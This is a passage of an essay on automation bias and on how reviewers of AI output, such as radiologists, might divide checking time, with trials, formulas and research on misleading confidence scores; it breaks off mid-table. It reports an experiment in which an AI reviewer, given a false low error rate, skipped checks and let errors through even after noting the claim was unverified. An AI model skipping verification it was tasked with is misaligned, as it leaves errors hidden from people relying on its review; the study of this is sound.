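Automation bias and algorithm aversion are both failures to give advice the right weight, and the right weight depends on how reliable the advice is. Suppose a radiologist is 80% sure that a mammogram is healthy, which means odds of 4 to 1, and an AI calls it cancer. If the AI is right 70% of the time for both healthy and cancerous mammograms, and makes its mistakes independently of the radiologist, its answer divides those odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3:

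4 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.7, so the mammogram is still 63% likely to be healthy

If the AI is right 90% of the time, its answer divides the odds by 9:

4 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.44, so the mammogram is only 31% likely to be healthy

The radiologist should keep the original answer in the first case and change it in the second. (A radiologist should still act on a small chance of cancer, but that decision depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.) The radiologists in the mammography experiment had seen ten correct suggestions in a row. They might reasonably have believed that the AI was right at least 90% of the time, but it was right 70% of the time in the rest of the experiment. So some of what looks like bias may have been a sensible inference from a misleading practice set.

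An inexperienced reader who is 60% sure should accept advice that an expert who is 95% sure should reject. If both overestimate how reliable their judgment is, the expert will reject more good advice than the inexperienced reader. Experience could therefore protect people against automation bias but make algorithm aversion worse.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to verify independently, and that explanations don't reliably reduce this deference.

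General attitudes to AI seem to matter less than one might expect. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians with a more positive attitude to AI were not significantly more likely to follow its labels. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study, messages meant to influence radiologists' attitudes to AI made no significant difference to their errors. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment said they thought less of AI advice but followed it anyway. A hospital whose staff report plenty of scepticism about AI can't conclude from this that they are catching its errors.

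A warning may help a little more. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that 93% of people who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 82% of those who had not. But people told to expect errors may also be more willing to say they saw some, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong.

Information about the particular answer may help more than a general warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases. ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Some physicians also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and a coloured rating that three other language models gave each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage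 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations, according to the trial's abstract. The first group saw both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

### Is it plausibility, or only advice?

All these experiments show that wrong advice can mislead people. They provide much less evidence on whether plausible wrong advice misleads people more, because most compared wrong advice with right advice, or an AI's advice with a human's. Few compared more plausible wrong advice with less plausible wrong advice.

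Advice can influence people without looking convincing. Physicians followed the label "highly sensitive" through 60 patients, although it came with no fluent explanation and no picture. NEJM Clinician describes the danger for the physicians who used ChatGPT as a "fluency trap", but that trial can't show that clumsier recommendations would have done less harm, because all of the flawed ones were presumably fluent. Sánchez notes that the effect of fluent AI language on doctors remains untested.

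The grading experiment suggests that people leave even obvious errors in place. A checklist showed the teachers that four of the student's five answers were correct, so a grade of 5 out of 10 was plainly too low. Many still didn't fully correct it, so oddness alone may not be enough to make reviewers reject an output.

The aneurysm software's ten false marks were all on structures that can look like aneurysms: loops in blood vessels, small branches, and funnel-shaped widenings where a branch begins. We expect even a first-year resident would dismiss an implausible mark, such as one on solid bone, but the software made none, so the experiment didn't test this.

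The chest X-ray experiment comes a little closer. Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice did more damage in some cases than in others, and the gap was large where the abnormality lay somewhere doctors often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. A report that misses something there may seem no more plausible than any other wrong report, but the evidence against it is harder to find. Like the result for hard-to-see people in Müller's railway experiment, this result does not separate plausibility from the difficulty of checking.

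The best evidence that the size of an error matters is still the experiment with teaching videos, where experts caught slightly wrong AI scores less often than badly wrong ones. But those experts had already rated each video themselves. A reviewer who starts from the AI's answer has no rating of their own to compare it with, so the difference between how often they catch slightly wrong answers and badly wrong ones could be larger or smaller.

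The false examination in the notes of a telephone consultation would make a better test. Researchers could vary whether the heading mentions the telephone, as before, and tell half of the reviewers that an AI wrote the note and the other half that a colleague did. If reviewers who defer to the AI stop checking, they should miss the false sentence about equally often with either heading. If they defer only until something looks wrong, the word "telephone" should still prompt many of them to correct the false sentence. Automation bias would then do most of its harm when the heading doesn't mention the telephone and the examination seems plausible.

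## Is it rational to check typical outputs less?

A reviewer who examines odd outputs closely and glances at typical ones could argue that reviewing time is limited and odd outputs are wrong more often. The reviewer is therefore more likely to find an error in a minute spent on an odd output than in a minute spent on a typical one, so odd outputs should come first.

In the invented population of 1,000 outputs, 40% of the odd outputs are wrong (20 of 50), compared with 2.1% of the typical ones (20 of 950). But half of the errors are among the typical outputs. It is rational to check the odd outputs first because they are more likely to be wrong, but a reviewer also needs to know when to move on to the typical ones.

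### How long to look

In 1957, B. O. Koopman worked out how to divide limited search effort among the places where a target might be. Solomon Lijo applies the same mathematics to AI drafts in *Counting the Bandages*.

Suppose a draft is wrong with probability q, and a reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is there. If every minute of looking has the same chance of revealing an error not yet found, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). An error that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs somebody c minutes later. The expected total cost of the draft, in minutes, is

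V + qR + q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)

Each extra minute of checking adds a minute to the first term and takes something off the last. The reviewer should stop when another minute would save less than a minute, which happens at

V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If q is below q†, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the reviewer shouldn't check at all.

Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to undo. That makes q† equal to 5/590, or 0.85%. With these costs, the formula gives the following for the invented population:

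| | Chance of being wrong | Best checking time for each | Errors caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd outputs (50) | 40% | 19.3 minutes | 19.6 | 0.4 |
| Typical outputs (950) | 2.1% | 4.5 minutes | 11.9 | 8.1 |

So the reviewer should check typical outputs less. After about 15 minutes on an odd output, the reviewer has a 95% chance of having found any error in it, and another minute there would find no more errors on average than the first minute on a typical output. A reviewer who couldn't tell odd outputs from typical ones would have to spend 7.8 minutes on each of the 1,000 to catch as many errors, which would take 129 hours instead of 88.

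But reviewers should still check typical outputs. There are so many that they should take up 72 of the 88 hours. Skipping them would save those 72 hours, but 12 more errors would escape, which would waste about 117 hours.

After this ideal reviewer has finished, 0.85% of each group is still wrong, because Koopman's solution leaves every place searched equally likely to contain a target. Since 95% of all outputs are typical, 95% of the missed errors look typical too. A hospital that finds that most of its missed errors were plausible can't conclude from this alone that its reviewers were careless.

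A better AI may not reduce the number of escaped errors either. If a new version made 10 errors in the 950 typical outputs instead of 20, the best checking time would fall from 4.5 minutes to 1.1, and about 8 errors would still escape. The number of escaped errors would fall only once q dropped below q†.

### When typical-looking errors are harder to find

The calculation assumes that errors take equally long to find in both groups. A plausible error may well take longer, because nothing in the draft shows where to look. If κ is 10 minutes for typical outputs, their q† doubles to 1.7%. The best checking time falls from 4.5 minutes to 2.2, because each minute of checking finds fewer errors, and about 16 of the 20 errors then escape. If κ is above 12.4 minutes, the reviewer should stop checking typical outputs altogether.

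The horseshoe kidney is a more extreme case. It appears in 0.2% of abdominal scans, so even if the software missed every one, the error rate would be well below the 0.85% threshold. If finding the mistake took five minutes, a reviewer with these costs shouldn't look for it. If it took half a minute, because the reviewer knew which slices to open, 26 seconds of looking would be worthwhile.

The assumption that every minute is equally useful also fails in real searches. A radiologist who has scrolled past the band of tissue, mistaking it for bowel, may make the same mistake in the tenth minute. Lijo tried other detection curves and found that the simple formula no longer held.

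### Trusting the AI too much

The formula gives the right checking time only if the reviewer knows q. Suppose a reviewer thinks errors are m times rarer than they are, but still checks every draft for a while. Compared with a reviewer who knows the true rate, this one loses

κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft

once we count the cost of the extra errors. With κ = 5 and m = 10, the overtrusting reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per draft but really loses 33.5. Overestimating the error rate tenfold costs only 7 minutes, so it is safer to trust the AI too little than too much.

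In our example, a much smaller mistake about the typical outputs would be enough to make a reviewer stop checking them. A reviewer who thought that 0.8% of them were wrong, instead of the actual 2.1%, would miss all 20 errors.

A reviewer could easily make that mistake. One who spent the ideal 4.5 minutes on each of 100 typical outputs would have a 28% chance of finding no errors, and might then reasonably conclude that there were hardly any. Lijo calculates that being 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85% requires 352 audited drafts in a row without an error. This assumes that the audits find every error, but audits can badly underestimate q when errors are hard to see.

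Lijo tested the effect of overtrust in an experiment with only AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, checked short briefs that gave nine financial figures for three companies. Each brief contained at most one planted error. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time, so a full check took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours, which made a full check worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

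In the main comparison, 30% of the 40 briefs were wrong. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it let no errors through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure afterwards. Using the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of losses from escaped errors.

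The reviewing model corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so it missed the error only when it didn't look up such a line. Also instructing it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that instruction, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

The type of planted error also seems to have mattered. When the reviewer had between one and nine lookups, it caught 89% of the errors in which one company's figure had replaced another's. That swap left the same number in the brief twice, which looks odd. The reviewer caught between 44% and 67% of the other kinds, such as a figure from the wrong period. The samples were small, but we would expect this pattern from a reviewer that uses a limited number of checks on whatever looks odd.

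The experiment tested one model that had been given explicit prices, and doing arithmetic with them is partly just following instructions. For evidence about people, *Counting the Bandages* cites a study in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time, compared with 38 minutes and 84.5% for those without it. The consultants using GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or they may have known how often it failed and not cared, since a wrong answer in an experiment has little consequence for the participant.

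### Errors that come in groups

The formula treats each output separately, but a model may make the same mistake in every case of the same kind. Finding one error can therefore lead the reviewer to others, which strengthens the argument for checking typical outputs. A radiologist who discovers that the software missed one horseshoe kidney can search old reports for more and warn colleagues. The ten minutes allowed for a repair do not include this benefit.

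Errors can also take less time to find when they are grouped. Suppose all 20 errors among the typical outputs came from 25 patients with unusual anatomy. Each of those patients would have an 80% chance of an error, and a reviewer who could identify them should spend nearly 23 minutes on each and almost none on the other 925. The reviewer would have to identify them from the scan or the medical history, because the AI's reports on them look the same as all the others.

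### Allocating readers by risk in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening tested this way of dividing radiologists' effort. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening by two radiologists or to AI-supported screening, in which software scored each mammogram for cancer risk before anybody read it.

In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. They were to recall women in the top 1% of risk for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, report what they found among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

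| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The software separated the risky cases far better than appearance does in our invented population. Only 15% of the cancers found were in the single-reader group, whereas half of the invented errors are in the typical group. Lång and colleagues assume a reading rate of 50 mammograms an hour. At that rate, finding one cancer took just over half an hour among women with a score of 10 and about 100 hours among those with scores of 1 to 7.

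The final results favored AI-supported screening. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, and that the AI group had 44% fewer readings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed or that had appeared since. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

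Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 of these later cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. That difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Sánchez notes that the trial was also not designed to measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

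The MASAI trial is strong evidence that a screening programme can safely spend less effort on low-risk cases. But each low-risk mammogram was still read by one radiologist, so the trial didn't test skipping them. The AI's marks on the images may also explain some of the extra cancers detected.

The cancers that most resemble plausible errors look normal to both the software and the radiologist. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which 87% to 90% of cancers detected at screening had a score of 10, compared with only 45% of those found between screenings. So under the trial's rules, more than half of these later cancers would have had a single reader. A second reader could not have found all of them, because many are not visible at the time of screening. Invasive lobular cancer can be subtle on a mammogram, and screening detected fewer cases in the AI group (31,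 compared with 40), though the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers expected a low score to make radiologists demand more evidence before recalling a woman, and a high score to make them demand less. The same kind of shift in criterion occurs when targets are rare, but here the researchers intended it. This shift helps if the scores are accurate. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the scores over time.

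### How people say they decide

Most people have no risk score for the AI answers they use. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 American adults. They asked an open question about whether, why and how people check, and received 890 usable answers. Three quarters of these respondents said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said always, and 24% said they rarely or never checked.

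Eleven per cent of respondents said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or absurd or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that these people may skip checking when the only errors are hard to detect. The true share could be much higher, because respondents answered in their own words and nobody asked them directly about suspicious output. The survey also dates from May 2025, and people may overstate how much they check.

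The reasons people gave for not checking correspond closely to the quantities in the formula. Some used AI only for unimportant tasks (low c). Others trusted it (a low estimate of q), and some said they had checked at first but stopped as their trust grew. Others thought checking took too long (high κ), and one wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". These can all be good reasons. The weakest is trust that grew because the person found no errors, since someone who checks only suspicious answers will rarely find plausible errors.

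### Who pays for an escaped error

A reviewer may know exactly how often the AI is wrong and still check too little, because somebody else bears the cost. In our example, checking typical outputs pays only for a person to whom an escaped error costs more than

R + κ/q = 10 + 5/0.021 ≈ 248 minutes

or just over four hours. Suppose an escaped error costs the organisation ten hours but the reviewer only one, perhaps in an awkward meeting. The reviewer's best choice is then to spend seven minutes on each odd output and none on the typical ones, and 25 of the 40 errors escape. If the cost to the reviewer is less than the effort of typing a correction, even an error the reviewer has noticed may go through.

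Doctors can face much larger costs because patients can sue them, but their risk of losing seems to depend on whether the AI flagged what they missed. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) describes experiments in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. When the AI had flagged it, 72.9% sided with the patient in a case of bleeding in the brain and 78.7% in a case of lung cancer. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half sided with the patient, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). That share fell to a third when jurors learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

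Radiologists who respond to this incentive will take the AI's marks seriously, and they may order unnecessary tests when they doubt a mark. They have less to fear from missing something the AI also missed, and plausible omissions get through in those cases. The incentive is probably weaker in practice, because few errors lead to a lawsuit and the percentages come from mock jurors, who do not hear a full trial.

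Jurors also seem to blame radiologists less when they visibly check the AI's work. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes another experiment with the brain bleed, in which 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. A hospital could use this to persuade radiologists that an independent reading protects them as well as their patients.

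The American Medical Association wants new laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients, according to Bettelheim. A shield would reduce defensive testing, but doctors would also lose less when an error escaped them. If developers had to pay instead, they would have more reason to reduce q, but doctors would have less reason to check for the remaining errors.

### When skipping typical outputs makes sense

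With the numbers in our example, everyone gains if reviewers spend less time on each typical output than on each odd one. Skipping typical outputs entirely, however, is worse than checking them for anyone who loses more than about four hours when an error escapes.

| Cost to the reviewer | Cost to the organisation | Who gains from skipping typical outputs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 hours | Under 4 hours | Both | Notes of an internal meeting, which the people who attended will correct |
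| Under 4 hours | Over 4 hours | Only the reviewer | Reports checked by a contractor who is paid for each one and never hears about mistakes |
| Over 4 hours | Under 4 hours | Only the organisation | Scans read by a doctor who fears being sued over a finding that rarely matters |
| Over 4 hours | Over 4 hours | Neither | Scans read by a doctor who treats the same patients later |

An organisation whose reviewers gain from skipping checks could increase the consequences they face for escaped errors, but too much blame makes careful reviewers defensive. Making errors easier to find doesn't have this drawback. If a plausible error took 2.5 minutes to find instead of five, checking typical outputs would be worthwhile for any reviewer who would lose more than about two hours from an escaped error. If an escaped error still meant ten hours of lost time, the ideal reviewer would spend four minutes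 on each typical output instead of 4.5, and only 4 of the 20 errors would escape instead of 8.

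## Why confidence scores miss errors driven by expectation

To divide checking time well, a reviewer needs to know how likely each output is to be wrong. The look of an output gives only a rough idea, but many AI systems can also give a numerical score for the model's confidence in its answer. The usual plan is to send outputs that score below a threshold to a person and accept the rest. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that measures confidence before the model writes anything, so that a hard case can go straight to a human.

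Using confidence scores to decide which answers need extra checks can work. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) reports that researchers could skip these checks on the 30% of text questions where Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, showed the least uncertainty, and still catch nearly all its failures. The approach is less promising for prior-driven errors, in which a model reports what is usual instead of what the input shows, because an answer can get a high confidence score just for being usual.

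### Three ways to measure confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Token probability is the simplest confidence signal. If a model answers "4" after giving that token a probability of 0.9, its confidence is 90%. For longer answers, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that an answer doesn't score poorly just for being long.

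Stated confidence is a number, such as "95%", that a model generates when prompted to rate its confidence in an answer. The model produces this number in the same way as any other text. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small language models give scores close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong.

Agreement, or self-consistency, measures how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. The model chooses its tokens partly at random, so its answers can differ. If eight of ten answers are "4", the confidence is 80%. Many systems also use the most common answer as the final one.

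### A dog with five legs

For *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of familiar animals. They then asked AI models, "How many legs does this animal have?"

Suppose a model sees a dog with five legs. Going by text alone, "4" might be 1,000 times as likely as "5". The picture favours "5", but suppose that only weak evidence from it reaches the answer and favours "5" by just 10 to 1. Then the odds are

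1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 to 1 in favour of "4", or a probability of about 99%

All three signals can fail together. Suppose a model wrongly answers "4" when asked how many legs a dog in a picture has, and the token probability is 99%. Ten samples then have a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of all being "4", because each is drawn with the same odds and takes no new evidence from the picture. The stated confidence will probably be high too, because it is so well known that dogs have four legs.

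Vo and colleagues tested five leading models from early 2025, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly but counted the legs of altered animals correctly only 2% of the time. Across seven kinds of picture, including an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe, the models were right 17% of the time and gave the expected wrong answer 76% of the time. When the researchers repeated each experiment five times, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

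Those models are now out of date. Roboflow's *Vision Evals* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon averages 89.4% on five general vision tasks and ranks first on counting. Current models can also count well when they have no expected answer. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash counted up to about 150 plain dots fairly accurately, although it did worse on photographs.

Models still make more errors on pictures that contradict common knowledge. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), a benchmark from November, the best commercial model was right about 60% of the time and people were right 96% of the time. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2026 on objects with an unusual number of parts, such as a chair with five legs, and the models counted correctly between 14% and 26% of the time. However, *SABRE* included only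 questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong, so these scores exaggerate how often models fail on altered pictures in general.

The wrong answers suggest that expectation caused the errors. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, counted correctly in 15.1% of altered pictures, gave the expected answer in 84.5%, and gave some other answer in 0.4%. If the model simply couldn't count, its mistakes should have been more varied.

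The same thing could happen with real scenes. In an example from *Seeing is Believing* (2026), a model relying on expectation would call a black swan white. But models don't always follow expectation. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), researchers changed the colours of familiar objects, and six models reported the new colour in 64% to 79% of clear pictures. As the researchers made the new colour harder to see, five of the six models leaned more towards the usual one. Expectation may therefore override a faint band of tissue on a scan more easily than a dog's fifth leg.

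### Calibrated on average, wrong on the unusual cases

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct.

A model can meet this standard on average and still be badly overconfident about unusual cases. Suppose it drafts 1,000 scan reports, all with 96% confidence:

| | Reports | Confidence | Correct | Share correct |
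|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical anatomy | 960 | 96% | 955 | 99.5% |
| Unusual anatomy | 40 | 96% | 5 | 12.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 96% | 960 | 96% |

In this invented example, the model is perfectly calibrated overall, but slightly underconfident about typical patients and far too confident about unusual ones. A hospital that sends a radiologist only the reports with confidence below 90% would release all 1,000 without review, including the 40 errors. The hospital would not detect this problem with an overall calibration test, because the model's average confidence matches the 96% of reports that are correct.

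Routing depends more on whether errors score lower than correct answers. Researchers often measure this with the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores lower than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 means the scores are no better than random guessing at telling the two apart.

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, compared several signals on two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They used ordinary questions about pictures, questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer (the ViLP benchmark), and altered pictures from Vo and colleagues. The first number in each cell is for Qwen and the second is for Gemma:

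| Signal | Ordinary questions | ViLP | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.64, 0.65 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.72, 0.60 |
| Uncertainty in token probabilities | 0.63, 0.53 | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.69 |
| Agreement in meaning across samples | 0.70, 0.73 | 0.54, 0.66 | 0.73, 0.70 |

On ViLP, stated confidence and token probabilities barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The altered pictures are less clear evidence against confidence scores, since agreement separated right from wrong about as well on them as on ordinary questions. But a value of 0.73 means that when a right answer is compared with a wrong one, the wrong one looks at least as certain about a quarter of the time.

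More accurate models are not necessarily better calibrated. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, both leading models in July 2026, beat the average young adult at spotting AI-generated portraits but were still less well calibrated.

Training for calibration may not fix the underlying problem either. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of what Qwen3-VL 8B had written about a picture before the model stated its confidence. The confidence hardly changed in 64–73% of cases. After calibration training, that share rose to 70–79%.

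Expectation doesn't cause every confident error. *VL-Calibration* (2026) sorted a model's confident mistakes by hand and found that the largest group was things the model had invented or misperceived. Answers in which an expectation overrode the picture were a smaller group, though expectation may also have influenced some of the inventions.

### When wrong answers agree

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (September 2026) tested how this affects agreement between answers. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, with reasoning switched on and off. Each model answered 1,171 maths, science and general-knowledge problems eight times in each mode. Four other models answered the same problems, bringing the total to 74,944 answers.

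Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. If a model gives n wrong answers, and nₐ of them are the particular answer a, the chance that two picked at random are the same is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

For example, if four of five wrong answers are "12" and the other is "7", C is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 0.6. Switching reasoning on raised the average C in all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of problems), with a median rise of 0.13. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The pattern also held when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning.

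Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. A hospital or company using a reasoning model would have fewer errors to catch, but repeated sampling would be less likely to expose those that remained. Agreement between answers still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the area under the curve was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without.

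Althoubi tried giving more weight to confident answers, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and problem set was significantly better than a simple majority vote. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the majority vote 98.5% of the time. In the smaller Qwen model with reasoning on, a high probability for the final answer slightly predicted that the answer was wrong, once Althoubi controlled for the other signals. Perhaps the model had already reached an answer while reasoning, so the probability measured how strongly the reasoning supported that answer.

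These were text problems, and the errors need not have come from expectations. In *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) used pictures that contradict common sense and sampled eight answers per picture from three open models. One picture shows a chair floating in mid-air. About seven in eight samples said it was on the floor, some with invented details about its legs resting on a rug, and about one in eight correctly said it was floating. A majority vote would get this wrong with 87.5% agreement.

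Taking eight samples instead of one raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer by 15 to 22 percentage points. But the three models gave the expected wrong answer 37% to 43% of the time, and the share of pictures on which all eight samples gave that answer was only 14 to 18 points lower. So on very roughly a quarter of the pictures, all eight samples agreed on the expected wrong answer, and no agreement threshold could flag those errors.

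### Removing or altering the picture

A more direct test is to ask the question again without the picture. If the model's confidence that the dog has four legs stays just as high, the picture probably contributed little to the answer. *Look Before You Commit* (2026) applied this test to models that fill in their text over several passes, and nearly 90% of their high-confidence choices hardly depended on the picture.

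This shows whether the model used the picture, but not whether the answer is wrong. When the dog is ordinary, a model may also correctly say "four" with or without the picture. "Two kidneys of normal size and position" would be a good guess for nearly every patient, even without the scan. If a hospital flagged every report that didn't depend on the scan, it might have to check hundreds of correct reports for each horseshoe kidney it found.

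Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the part of each picture that the question was about. This left the token probabilities almost unchanged for 40% to 97% of questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. Information about the blur had often entered the model. On 83 pictures where the blur made little difference to one model, a simple classifier could detect the blur from each model's image encoder with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models changed their top answer only 2% to 11% of the time.

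The blur test had mixed results in finding errors. When Qwen3-VL 8B answered questions about whether an object was present, 10.5% of the answers least affected by blurring were wrong, compared with none of those most affected. On a benchmark of basic visual features, the pattern reversed, with errors in 15% of the least affected answers and 25% of the most affected. Ordinary token probability was the best signal in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark that Zhang tested, but it can't catch errors made with high confidence. In six examples, three models all gave the same kind of wrong answer with probabilities above 0.99, and blurring made almost no difference.

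Ta and colleagues instead added faint random noise to the whole picture to make ten versions, collected an answer to each, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. On the altered pictures from Vo and colleagues, this raised the area under the curve from 0.73 to 0.83 for Qwen and from 0.70 to 0.78 for Gemma. On ViLP, it raised Qwen's result from 0.54 to 0.65 but hardly changed Gemma's. Noise could also backfire when an abnormality is faint, because it weakens the visual evidence and may push the model further towards the usual answer.

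### Training a separate error detector

Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a small separate program to use a model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answer would be right. During training, the program received the model's activity for each real picture and for a black rectangle in its place. For questions the model had answered correctly, training penalised the program unless it gave the real picture a clearly higher score than the rectangle. In use, the program needs only the real picture, so it adds little computation.

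The researchers trained the detector on 20,000 questions and tested it with five open models on about 30,500 more, including medical and financial ones. It separated right from wrong answers with an average area under the curve of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for asking the model how confident it was. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to 7. A similar detector that wasn't given the black rectangles reached 0.77, so most of the improvement came from training a detector at all.

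If answers that the detector scored above 80% skipped review, errors would still get through, because about 9% of those answers were wrong. The test questions also weren't mainly about rare or altered scenes, although the detector's confidence was most accurate on questions where the model's answer didn't depend on the picture. The detector needs access to a model's internal activity, so a hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet couldn't build one itself.

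### What a displayed score does to the reviewer

Many organisations will still have a person check every output, with the confidence score shown beside it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues warn that in medicine, finance or law, people could cause harm by accepting an answer just because its score is high.

A high score can mislead even a careful reviewer who has noticed the problem. Suppose a radiologist sees the band of tissue and, allowing for how rare the condition is, puts the odds that the kidneys are joined at 4 to 1. The draft says "two normal kidneys" with 99% confidence. If the radiologist treats this as independent evidence, the odds become

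4 ÷ 99 ≈ 0.04, so the kidneys seem only about 4% likely to be joined

But if the model would have shown 99% for almost any scan, its confidence reflects little more than how rare the condition is. The radiologist has already taken that rarity into account, so should still think the kidneys are 80% likely to be joined.

A high score also gives a reviewer a reason to check less. In the earlier example, an error took five minutes to find on average, and missing it lost ten hours. On those figures, a reviewer who believes a displayed confidence of 99% should spend only about 50 seconds on the draft, which gives a 15% chance of finding an error if there is one. Above about 99.2%, the reviewer shouldn't check at all. This would be sensible if the score were accurate for the patient in question, but it may be far too high for a patient with unusual anatomy.

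Two experiments described earlier suggest that displayed scores affect people. Physicians using ChatGPT did better when they also saw its average accuracy and a coloured rating from three other models. But the researchers had planted the errors in that trial, and other models may spot planted errors more easily than errors that come from an expectation they share with ChatGPT. In the British mammogram study, low suspicion scores may have reassured readers about marks on a healthy mammogram. The same reassurance would do harm if the AI gave a cancer a low score.

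A more direct test would show all reviewers the same wrong draft, but give some a confidence score of 60% and others 99%. If high scores discourage checking, the reviewers who see 99% should open the scan less often and correct fewer errors. Showing scores only when they are low, as warnings, might not avoid the problem, because reviewers could learn to treat a draft without a warning as safe.

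## Do explanations and saliency maps help reviewers?

An explanation might let a radiologist check whether the man's kidneys are joined, which a confidence score can't do. Many AI systems can explain an answer, either with a few sentences of reasoning or with a saliency map (often called a heatmap), which marks the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the answer.

Ideally, explanations would lead reviewers to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. But an explanation could also just make every answer more convincing, and reviewers would then accept more of both. These invented figures show the difference:

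| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
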